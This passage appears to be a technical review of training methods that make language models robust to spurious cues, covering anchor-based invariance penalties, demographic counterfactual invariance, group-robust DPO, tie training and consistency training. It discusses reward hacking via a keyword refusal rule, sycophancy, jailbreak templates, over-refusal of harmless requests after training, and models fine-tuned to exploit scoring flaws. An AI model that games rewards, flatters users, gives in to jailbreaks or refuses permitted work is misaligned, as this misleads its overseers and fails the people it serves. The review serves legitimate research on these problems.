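They trained Qwen-2.5-14B for 3,000 steps on a mixture of three domains. The safety prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the open variants wrapped these in common jailbreak templates. The moral reasoning prompts paired clear-cut scenarios with open dilemmas, and the mathematics prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Rules scored the anchors and the mathematics answers. For open safety and moral prompts, a frozen copy of the same model judged the responses during training, and GPT-4.1 scored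 the final evaluation. The out-of-distribution tests used prompts that different models had written by different procedures.

### AIR's results

The main measure is the share of task groups in which the model gets every variant right. This is much stricter than accuracy on single prompts. GPT-5.2, which Wang and colleagues tested for comparison, handled 85% of the out-of-distribution safety prompts correctly but got every variant right in only 26.5% of the groups. The table gives the share of fully correct groups for each training method. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses the probabilities of whole responses rather than single tokens.

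| Method | Safety, familiar (%) | Moral, familiar (%) | Maths, familiar (%) | Safety, new (%) | Moral, new (%) | Maths, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4 | 7.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |
| GSPO | 70.2 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 54.9 |
| GSPO with V-REx | 33.2 | 10.8 | 58.9 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 45.1 |
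| GSPO with AIR | 98.1 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |

With GRPO, AIR raised the average over the three new test sets from 23.1% to 56.5%, a gain of 33.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 points on familiar prompts. Safety and moral reasoning improved in every comparison.

Mathematics results fell in two of the four comparisons. With GRPO, the share on familiar problems fell from 64.6% to 63.7%, a difference of one group out of 113. With GSPO, the share on new problems fell from 54.9% to 51.3%, a difference of four groups. Both drops could be due to chance. Rules score nearly all the mathematics prompts, so the anchors are hardly more reliable than the other variants and AIR has less to correct.

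The evidence that V-REx does harm is weaker than it appears in the table. On new safety prompts, the drop from 13.7% to 8.8% is a drop from 14 groups to nine out of 102, which could be due to chance. The drop on new moral prompts, from 20 groups to five out of 136, is clearer. The large drops on familiar prompts are harder to interpret, because 35.4% and 33.2% don't correspond to whole numbers of groups out of 104, as every other model's familiar safety score does. They may be averages over several runs or come from a different set of groups.

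The theorem may not explain these drops either. Rewards in this experiment range from −2 to 3.75, so the gap between two contexts can't exceed 5.75, and the theorem applies only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.17. Wang and colleagues set AIR's coefficient to 0.0008. If V-REx ran with a similar value, its penalty was about 200 times too weak to make a worse anchor worthwhile. GRPO standardises its rewards, so the threshold doesn't carry over exactly, but it would have to be far lower for the theorem to apply.

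AIR's own gains raise the same question. With a gap of 1 and a reward of 2.5, the extra term has a weight of 0.002, while GRPO's advantages are usually around 1 in size. The code may scale the two terms differently, for instance by averaging one of them over tokens. Or AIR may help where GRPO has no signal. If all three responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their GRPO advantages are all zero, but AIR's term generally isn't. Replacing $\Delta_s$ with a constant would show how much of the gain depends on the anchors.

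### The keyword test

Wang and colleagues also tested AIR with a deliberately bad reward. For open safety prompts, they replaced the judge with a rule that gave full marks to any response containing a stock refusal phrase like "I am sorry", but they kept the proper scoring for the anchors. Policies trained with and without AIR both learned to score nearly the maximum under this rule. A strict judge rated the policy trained with AIR substantially safer than the one trained by GRPO alone, which did badly.

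They conclude that AIR rules out the shortcut by carrying the reliable signal from the anchors over to the open prompts. The formula doesn't support this explanation. For an open prompt, the gradient of the AIR penalty is

$$2\,(R_o-R_a)\,\nabla R_o.$$

The penalty's gradient for a prompt is a number times the gradient of that prompt's own risk. The number can speed up, slow down or reverse learning from the keyword rule, but it can't replace the rule with a better one. A real refusal and a harmful answer that begins with an apology earn the same keyword reward, so they have the same effect on $R_o$. Once every response contains the apology phrase, the expected gradient of the penalty is zero, whether or not the responses are safe.

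The benefit must have been less direct. Perhaps AIR slowed learning from the keyword rule early on, and the policy learned more from the anchors before it came to rely on the shortcut. Because both kinds of prompt share a network, what the policy learned from the anchors could then have carried over to its open responses. That would still be useful, but it depends on the order of events in training and on how much the contexts share. Anchors about a different kind of harm might not help at all.

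### Rewards under different prompts

AIR compares mean rewards between prompts, as group invariant policy learning does. This comparison is unreliable when the rewards come from an ordinary reward model, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry training loss.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. One prompt might ask how a white person can reach a savings goal, and the other how a black person can. For many requests, race or gender is irrelevant, so the two answers should be equally good and similar in substance.

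Standard reward models are sensitive to mentions of gender and race. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests for this by putting a sentence like "I am a woman." before a response and leaving the rest unchanged. Demir and colleagues instead changed the race or gender in the prompt. They used Skywork, an open reward model, to score responses with no gendered or racial words under both versions of each prompt. The same response scored 0.243 higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one.

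These differences have two parts. About 0.24 is a constant advantage for the white or male prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for each prompt, so this part disappears in training. The rest, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. GRPO doesn't remove this bonus, because the bonus affects which responses to a prompt score best. This rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender even when the request gives no reason to.

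The constant part causes errors in any method that equalises mean rewards. Suppose the answers to both prompts are equally good, but the mean rewards are 5.00 under the female prompt and 5.24 under the male one. A penalty on the difference would push the policy to write worse answers for men or better ones for women. If it lowered the male mean to 5.00, the reported rewards would be equal, but the answers for men would be worse by 0.24.

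*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) states that mean rewards indicate which prompts are harder only if all prompts share a fixed range on which a higher value always means a better outcome. Test-case pass rates meet this condition, but Bradley–Terry rewards do not.

The groups that Zheng and colleagues infer could suffer from the same error. They come from ordinary reward-model scores on many unrelated prompts, so some "difficult" data may consist of prompts that the reward model happens to score low.

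### Four ways to link a pair of prompts

Demir and colleagues compare four training objectives. Below, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts in a pair, and $y$ and $y'$ are the policy's responses to them.

*Response matching* compares the text directly. At each position in a response, it computes the policy's next-token probabilities under both prompts and penalises the difference. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as a changed pronoun.

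*Reward symmetrisation* scores each response under both prompts and trains on the average. Before scoring a response under the other prompt, a fixed set of rules, written $\tau$, swaps the demographic words, so that "she can call her doctor" becomes "he can call his doctor". The training reward is

$$\tfrac12\big[r(x,y)+r(x',\tau(y))\big].$$

Averaging a response's scores across prompts lowers the reward for a response that does well only under its own prompt. But the average doesn't penalise the difference between scores, so a response with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with scores of 5 and 5.

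*Reward expectation matching* penalises the difference between the mean rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$ under the two prompts:

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2.$$

GRPO needs a reward for each response, so Demir and colleagues turn this penalty into a correction:

$$-\alpha\,(\bar r_{-i}-\bar r')\,(r_i-\bar r_{-i}).$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's own reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and $\bar r'$ is the mean reward under the other prompt. The estimated gap excludes $r_i$ because including it would bias the update. AIR's formula doesn't exclude it, even though it estimates its gap from only three responses per prompt.

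Suppose the other responses to $x$ average 5, the responses to $x'$ average 4, and $\alpha=0.1$. A response to $x$ that scores 6 gets a correction of −0.1, and one that scores 4 gets +0.1. Like a symmetric penalty, the correction therefore favours worse answers to the better-served prompt, while the ordinary GRPO reward favours better ones.

This objective has the scale problem. *Transformed reward expectation matching* fixes it by comparing both sets of answers under one prompt, and then repeating the comparison under the other:

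$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2+\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2.$$

Any constant that the reward model adds under $x$ appears in both terms of the first difference and cancels. In the example with means of 5.00 and 5.24, the answers for men would average 5.00 under the female prompt, the same as the answers for women, so the penalty would be zero.

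The transformed version also detects tailoring that the plain version misses. Suppose the policy writes one style for women and another for men, and the reward model gives each style 5.3 under its own prompt and 5.0 under the other. The mean reward is 5.3 for both prompts, so plain matching imposes no penalty. The transformed objective finds a difference of 0.3 between the styles under each prompt.

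Two groups can receive the same mean reward on the same prompt and still be treated differently. A warm, vague answer can earn the same score as a blunt, detailed one, and a mix of excellent and poor answers can have the same mean score as a set of mediocre ones.

### Results when the detail is irrelevant

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 prompt pairs and labelled them with a language model. In 1,737 *invariant* pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, race or gender should make no difference. They first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts that don't mention people, which gave a starting point with little demographic bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps of GRPO with the Skywork reward on invariant pairs.

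Plain GRPO made the responses more helpful according to the reward model, but also more biased. Of the five trained policies, it had the largest difference between groups in yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three language models also scored open-ended responses on four criteria: whether the substance, the tone and the assumed ability of the user would stay the same for another group, and whether the response made uninvited comments about race or gender. Plain GRPO scored lowest on all four.

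All four objectives reached about the same reward as plain GRPO on prompts without demographic details. Their remaining failures differed.

| Objective | What it compares | Typical remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Next-token probabilities | Inserted demographic phrases, and answers that drift apart |
| Reward symmetrisation | Nothing directly; it averages one response's two scores | Whole paragraphs of commentary on race or gender |
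| Reward expectation matching | Mean rewards under different prompts | Identity or diversity themes for one group only |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Mean rewards under the same prompt | Occasional comments or disclaimers |

The judges scored transformed matching highest, as expected from the scale argument, but their ratings are noisy. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.26 on invariant pairs), and each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine the other version.

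Token-level agreement can be misleading. Response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended responses. In one example, the policy's next-token probabilities were almost identical for the two savings prompts, but the answer for the white user said that race was irrelevant and gave general advice, while the answer for the black user recommended black-led institutions and offered encouraging statistics about black savers. The penalty compares next-token probabilities under the two prompts after the same opening text. Once an answer has started a sentence about black-led banks, the policy will probably continue it similarly under either prompt. The important difference is in the few tokens where such a sentence begins, and averaging over several hundred tokens hides it.

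No objective kept the policy as unbiased as it was before reinforcement learning. Even with transformed matching, the reward model scored the answers written for a group higher than the swapped answers written for its counterpart, by 0.41 to 0.97 depending on the group. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 further reduced the difference in yes-or-no decisions, but lowered the reward and the judges' scores.

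The word-swapping rules limit the method too. They don't change names, and they swap every gendered word they cover, including those that refer to someone else. A language model could make better substitutions, but it would have to rewrite every response during training and might introduce biases of its own.

### When the detail matters

Demir and colleagues labelled 379 pairs *dependent* because the two answers should differ. These include requests for notable female or male filmmakers and health questions where the person's sex changes the risks. They labelled another 466 pairs *agnostic* because the answers could reasonably match or differ, as with advice before a blind date.

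In a second experiment, they trained on a mix of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts without demographic details, but applied the invariance objective, either reward symmetrisation or transformed matching, only to the invariant pairs. On held-out dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell during plain GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with either objective. Both objectives also beat plain GRPO on the agnostic pairs, whether the judges used the criteria for invariant or for dependent requests.

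The multiple-choice results were less favourable. Some questions require the model to recognise a real difference between groups, such as one written into law. Models trained with plain GRPO or reward symmetrisation became more accurate on these questions, while the model trained with transformed matching stayed below both. The difference in yes-or-no decisions was the same for all three methods by the end. Applying the objective selectively preserved the quality of open-ended answers, but transformed matching probably still taught the policy to ignore demographic information in some cases where it mattered.

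The method also depends on someone deciding which pairs are invariant. Demir and colleagues instructed the labelling model to treat positively framed requests as invariant by default, and to label a pair dependent only if the model could identify the content that should differ. A developer who thinks financial advice should mention programmes for particular communities would label the savings example differently, and training would produce different behaviour.

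### Different scorers for anchors and open prompts

AIR avoids one form of the scale problem because its scorers give fixed rewards, with no arbitrary constant for each prompt. But the same reward can mean different things for an anchor and an open prompt.

An open safety response earns 2.5 if the judge finds it safe and friendly, 1.25 if it is merely safe, and −1 if it is unsafe. In mathematics, a correct answer earns 2.5 and a wrong one −1. Suppose the safety anchors use the mathematics values. A policy that answers every anchor correctly and refuses every harmful request politely but curtly would have a gap of 1.25 between the two contexts, although it behaves safely in both. Another policy might get 80% of the anchors right, for a mean of 1.8, and give safe and friendly refusals to every open request, for a mean of 2.5. Under AIR, this surplus of 0.7 would count as a sign of reward hacking.

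Guessing distorts the comparison further, because a policy that answers at random gets about half of true-or-false questions right but almost no open word problems.

Scoring both sets of answers under one prompt would not work here. A man's savings plan can become a woman's after a few substitutions, but the letter B is not a reply to a role-play. Developers would have to make the scores comparable in some other way:

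- They could have a stronger judge label a sample of answers in both contexts, then convert each scorer's rewards to the probability that an answer is acceptable. This gives the numbers a common meaning, but only while the conversion stays accurate for the policy's newest responses.
- They could subtract a typical reward for each prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does this in its evaluation, using the median score of the initial model's responses. It removes any constant, but it also sets the initial gap to zero, so a policy that started out unsafe in role-plays would appear to be equally safe everywhere.
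- With a learned reward model, they could train on comparisons between answers to *different* prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows to be compatible with the theory. Such comparisons tie the scales together, though annotators may find it hard to say whether a good refusal is better than a correct sum.

Even with comparable scores, AIR can't distinguish an inflated open reward from an accurate one. A model may reason better in free text than in a multiple-choice format, so its open answers can be better than its anchors and correctly score higher. The penalty discourages this difference just as it discourages an inflated one.

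How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. The two-context objective favours *worse* open answers once their reward exceeds the anchor by more than $1/(4\lambda)$. This threshold is 0.25 with $\lambda=1$, but over 300 with the published coefficient of 0.0008, which these rewards can't reach. At that coefficient, even the largest possible surplus would weaken the incentive to improve open answers by less than 2%. On these figures, AIR hardly suppresses either real improvement or reward hacking.

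A one-sided penalty would remove the conflict by acting only when the open context falls below the anchor:

$$\max\big(0,\;R_o-\operatorname{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

This is close to the minimum standard that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend, with the anchor setting the minimum. It would never penalise a policy for doing better on open prompts than on multiple-choice questions. It would also have no effect in the keyword test once the false reward exceeded the anchor's, so a developer using it would need a separate check on the open scorer.

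## Alternatives that reweight groups or change the data

An invariance penalty compares environments, so it can't detect a spurious feature that behaves the same way in all of them. It also can't distinguish a spurious feature from a real difference in what people want. Three other approaches avoid some of these problems. *Worst-case training* changes how much each group's comparisons count. *Tie training* adds pairs of equally good responses to the training data. *Consistency training* teaches a model to ignore a cue in the prompt by training it to give the same answer it gives without the cue.

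### Training for the worst group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt DPO to comparisons from several groups of annotators or several topics. Their method, *group robust preference optimisation*, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g R^g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g R^g(\theta).$$

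$R^g$ is the DPO risk in group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. In practice the weights change gradually. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the pooled data, and note its group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the comparison, with a correction for the size of the group.
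3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Make a DPO update on the comparison, scaled by its group's weight.

On a dataset of opinions from around the world, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups and smaller gaps in loss between groups.

The method also adds a description of the group to each prompt, so the policy can answer different groups differently. Suppose 80% of comparisons come from people who choose reply 1 over reply 2 nine times out of ten, and the other 20% come from people with the opposite taste.

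| Training | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, group not stated | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| Worst-case, group not stated | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either method, group stated in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When groups prefer different replies and the prompt doesn't state the user's group, worst-case training makes the policy indifferent between the replies, which serves no group well. Stating the group in the prompt solves this problem, even with plain DPO, but someone has to know each user's group at deployment. Once the group is stated, reweighting matters mainly when the policy can't fit every group well, perhaps because one group has little data. An invariance penalty would instead penalize the disagreement between groups.

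### Why the worst group can improve while length stays

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, there is an equilibrium where changing only the policy cannot lower the weighted loss and changing only the group weights cannot raise it. As with worst-case training in the first section, the policy at this equilibrium minimises some weighted average of the groups' losses, so it still relies on a spurious feature that helps in every mixture of the groups.

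In the accuracy-and-length example from the DPO section, the longer response wins 90% of comparisons in environment A, 80% in B and 10% at deployment, while the more accurate response wins 75% in all three. B has a higher loss than A, so worst-case training puts all its weight on B.

| Policy | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss at deployment | Ordered correctly at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.423 | 1.38 | 10% |
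| Worst-case | 0.308 | 0.415 | 1.17 | 10% |
| Accuracy only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% |

The worst group's loss falls from 0.423 to 0.415, as intended. But the policy still follows length when length conflicts with accuracy, as it does under plain DPO.

Worst-case training can make a policy favor length over accuracy even when plain DPO does not. In the same section's example, careful annotators pick the more accurate response 90% of the time and careless annotators 60%, while both groups pick the longer response 70% of the time. Plain DPO learns a margin of 1.10 for accuracy and 0.85 for length, so the policy follows accuracy when the two conflict. Worst-case training fits only the careless group, because that group has the higher loss. The margins are then 0.41 for accuracy and 0.85 for length, so the policy follows length instead.

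### Guarding against shifts within groups

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes two methods from 2025 that guard against distribution shifts beyond new mixtures of the same groups. KLDPO minimises the worst loss over all preference distributions within a chosen KL divergence of the training data, and WDPO does the same with the Wasserstein distance.

A KL limit can cover a reversal in how length predicts the winner, because an adversary can give more weight to the comparisons in the pooled data that the shorter response won. But the limit has to be very loose. In the example, the deployment distribution has a KL divergence of 1.40 from the pooled training data. A distribution in which accuracy and length each predict the winner only half the time is much closer, at 0.48. No policy that uses these two features can beat the untrained reference model on that closer distribution, so with a limit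 of 1.40 the safest policy is the reference model. KL divergence measures how much the data change but not how plausible the change is.

TPO, Jian and Yang's own method, separates three kinds of shift and gives each its own limit:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\omega}\,\sum_g \omega_g\,\max_{Q_g}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[-\log\sigma(\text{margin})\big].$$

The group weights $\omega$ have to stay close to the training proportions. Within each group, an adversary can change the distribution $Q_g$ by slightly altering each prompt's numerical representation, using a few steps of gradient ascent on the loss. It can also flip up to a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels.

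The label flips have a simple effect. Reversing a comparison with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$, so the adversary flips labels only where the margin is positive. The worst-case loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(0,m),$$

which is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho=0.05$ the best margin is 2.94, whereas plain DPO would raise the margin without limit on a comparison it can fit. This discourages overconfidence, but it treats a margin from accuracy and a margin from length alike.

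Jian and Yang tested TPO on preferences built from a dataset of emotional text, which they clustered into six groups. To test group shift, they changed the groups' proportions at test time. The combined test also replaced prompt words with synonyms and blended two reward functions to change the preferences. The table gives accuracies for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

| Method | Group shift, average (%) | Group shift, worst group (%) | Combined shift, average (%) | Combined shift, worst group (%) |
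|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 82.7 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group weights only | 83.0 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt changes only | 82.8 | 80.4 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, label flips only | 82.8 | 78.0 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all three | 84.6 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

The version with only group weights reduces to group robust preference optimisation, and it hardly improved the worst group even under the group shift it was designed for. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 83.4% on the worst group, the same as DPO. Altering the prompts helped Qwen far more. None of these tests deliberately reverses the link between an irrelevant feature and the preferred response, so they provide little evidence about spurious features.

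### When unlimited data doesn't help

The account of the DPO margin in the first section builds on Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study log-linear policies and assume that margins are small, so that the logistic function is nearly a straight line. Let $\mu$ hold the average differences between winner and loser in each feature, and let $\Sigma$ hold the average products of those differences. With unlimited data, the weights $w$ that DPO gives the features in the margin satisfy

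$$\Sigma w = 2\mu.$$

For one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the solution for the spurious weight is

$$w_s=\frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

They prove that $w_s$ is non-zero if winners and losers differ on average in the spurious feature ($\mu_s\neq0$) or if the spurious and core differences are correlated ($\Sigma_{cs}\neq0$), except at special values where the two terms cancel.

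For example, suppose the differences in accuracy and length between paired responses each have a mean square of 1, the product of the two differences averages 0.5, and winners are more accurate by 0.2 on average.

| Average difference in length | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

In the first row, length doesn't predict the winner on average, but its correlation with accuracy gives it a negative weight. In the last row, most of the weight that accuracy should have goes to length.

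The middle row is the exception noted in the first section, the case where annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with accuracy as the only input. The word "generically" excludes this case, even though the standard model of preferences holds exactly there.

A second theorem bounds the gap between the trained policy and the best policy for the deployment data. One part of the bound comes from estimating the weights with limited data, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, apart from a small regularisation term. The other part comes from the shift between training and deployment, and more training data doesn't change it. The proof also assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that the deployment data don't vary much in directions where the training data contain little information.

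A spurious weight does harm only when the feature's statistics change. To first order, the average log-likelihood changes by half the spurious weight times the change in the feature's average difference between winners and losers. In the last row of the table, if winners go from 0.3 longer to 0.3 shorter, the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.16.

Moya and colleagues also trained small neural networks on features scrambled with a random nonlinear function. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as they added training data.

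### Training on ties

Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways. Each tie enters the ordinary DPO loss with a randomly chosen winner. For a tie with margin $m$, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2. Since the two responses differ only in spurious features, the policy can reduce the loss only by relying on those features less.

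Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties, whose mean squared difference in the spurious feature is $\sigma^2$. In the two-feature case, the equations of Moya and colleagues give

$$\frac{w_s\text{ with ties}}{w_s\text{ without ties}}=\frac{\alpha D}{\alpha D+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}, \qquad D=\Sigma_{ss}-\frac{\Sigma_{cs}^2}{\Sigma_{cc}}.$$

$D$ is the part of the variation in length that accuracy doesn't explain. In the last row of the example, $D$ is 0.75. If a quarter of the pairs are ties with $\sigma^2=5$, the weight on length falls from 0.53 to 0.17 and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.13 to 0.32.

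The guarantee is weaker with several spurious features. Moya and colleagues prove that, under an additional regularity condition, the overall size of the spurious weights, measured to account for how much each feature varies, doesn't grow, although an individual weight could still increase.

If longer responses win 85% of the time in every environment, an invariance penalty has no difference between environments to penalize, but ties between long and short answers still lower the weight on length. This works without anyone naming the feature, as long as some of the tied answers differ in it.

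In the neural network experiment, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlations were reversed. Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model to choose the better of two hotels, based on features like price, distance and rating. Other details, such as the building's age and the lobby's size, were irrelevant but correlated with quality in the training data.

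| Training | Same correlations (%) | Correlations removed (%) | Correlations reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| DPO with ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The gain from 64.2% to 86.7% came with no loss on familiar data. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well on all three tests if the hotels are equally hard to compare, but the model trained with ties did worst on the test where the correlations were absent. The tests may differ in difficulty, or the model may still use some of those details in a more complicated way.

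### Finding true ties

In the hotel task, the researchers could calculate how good each hotel was. For real responses, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good, and that judgement may have the same bias that the ties are supposed to remove.

Suppose the judge values accuracy but also gives some credit for length, at a rate of $b$ units of accuracy per unit of length. Two answers that seem equal to this judge then differ in accuracy by $-b$ times their difference in length. For these pairs, the margin is

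$$m=(w_s-b\,w_c)\,\Delta\phi_s,$$

where $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in length. Training pushes the margin to zero, so it pushes $w_s$ towards $b\,w_c$ instead of zero. Ties can therefore make the policy about as unbiased as the person who judged them, but no better. This is still useful if the ordinary comparisons come from hurried annotators and a more careful judge checks the ties. Ties would not help with a flaw that deceives the careful judge too.

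When a judge recognises a near-tie, asking it which answer is slightly better and training on its choice is risky, because irrelevant features are most likely to sway close decisions. If the judge leans even slightly towards longer answers, these new comparisons would teach the policy to prefer length. Labelling these pairs at random avoids this. The ties don't have to be exact, and the language-model experiment used approximate ones.

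Developers could also build comparisons in which the better answer is the shorter one. The policy learns more from each of these than from a tie, but developers must first identify length as the problem. Too many of these comparisons would bias the policy against long answers, whereas a tie stops affecting training once its margin is zero.

Moya and colleagues suggest several sources of ties. If developers know which feature is spurious, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as length, style and formatting, they can rewrite answers to vary each one while keeping the content. Labeling these pairs at random also prevents traces of the rewriting from predicting the winner. If developers have no particular features in mind, Moya and colleagues propose building tie-like pairs from responses to different prompts. Annotators could also mark two answers as equally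 good, though some would do so out of carelessness.

### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate how much each tie would reduce spurious reliance, which they measure by the average square of the spurious part of the margin. The effect of a tie depends on its margin and on whether its update, after DPO has readjusted the core weights, points against the policy's current spurious reliance. Some updates point in the same direction as that reliance and increase it.

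The full calculation requires the gradient of every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. A cheaper rule is to run the trained policy on all the candidates and keep the ones with the largest margins, positive or negative. If the spurious differences among the ties follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

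$$m\tanh(m/2).$$

A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

The researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO. They made a candidate tie from each comparison by changing the irrelevant features of the winning response, selected some of these ties, and trained a new model from scratch on the comparisons and selected ties. In the hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 large-margin ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safe response always won, but it usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer at test. Accuracy was 68.4% with large-margin ties and 59.3% with random ties. The advantage shrinks as the selection grows to include nearly all the candidates, so the method mainly avoids training on unnecessary ties.

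Selecting by margin could backfire if some of the ties are false. When one answer in a supposed tie is really better, a good policy will give it a large margin, and the rule will tend to select that pair. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs are false ties and have the largest margins. They make up 5% of the pool but 10% of a selection of 500. Training on them teaches the policy to ignore real differences in quality. The researchers controlled how they made the ties, so their experiments didn't test this, and they leave how to construct reliable ties as an open problem.

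### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Ties remove reliance on features of the response, while consistency training deals with features of the prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a role-play wrapped around a harmful request. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write the goal in *Position* as $f(g(x))=f(x)$, where $g$ adds the irrelevant text. They point out that sycophancy can be invisible until we compare answers to related prompts.

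Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two ways to train for this. Both start from a *clean* prompt and a *wrapped* version of it that contains the cue. In *bias-augmented consistency training*, an existing method, the model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. *Activation consistency training*, which they introduce, matches the model's internal activations $h$ instead:

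$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped})-\operatorname{sg}[h_{t,l}(\text{clean})]\big\|^2\Big].$$

The average is over the layers $l$ and the tokens $t$ that both versions share at the end of the prompt. The clean activations come from the model before training. The stop-gradient keeps them fixed, much as it fixes the anchor in AIR, so the model can't reduce the loss by making its clean answers worse.

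Before training on activations, Irpan and colleagues checked that changing them affected the model's answers. They copied activations from the clean prompt into a two-billion-parameter Gemma model while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

They also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, to reduce sycophancy and, separately, to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For the DPO row in the table, they used the clean answer as the preferred response and the answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one.

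| Training | Wrong suggestion avoided (%) | Knowledge questions correct (%) | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Outputs | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |

Training on outputs nearly eliminated these jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this, though they didn't try it. Training on activations had few side effects on refusals but stopped far fewer jailbreaks, and its effect on sycophancy was within the margin of error. Sycophancy fell much more in models that were more sycophantic to begin with. In a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, either method raised the rate of avoiding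 the wrong suggestion from 67.8% to about 80%.

Consistency training has a practical advantage over a penalty on average rewards because it gives every wrapped prompt its own target. A policy can't meet these targets by giving equally bad answers everywhere, unless its answers to the clean prompts were already bad.

### When the clean answer is already bad

Africa and Mani tested that exception in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table gives the change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues compared. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

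| Misbehaviour | Outputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a spurious feature of restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
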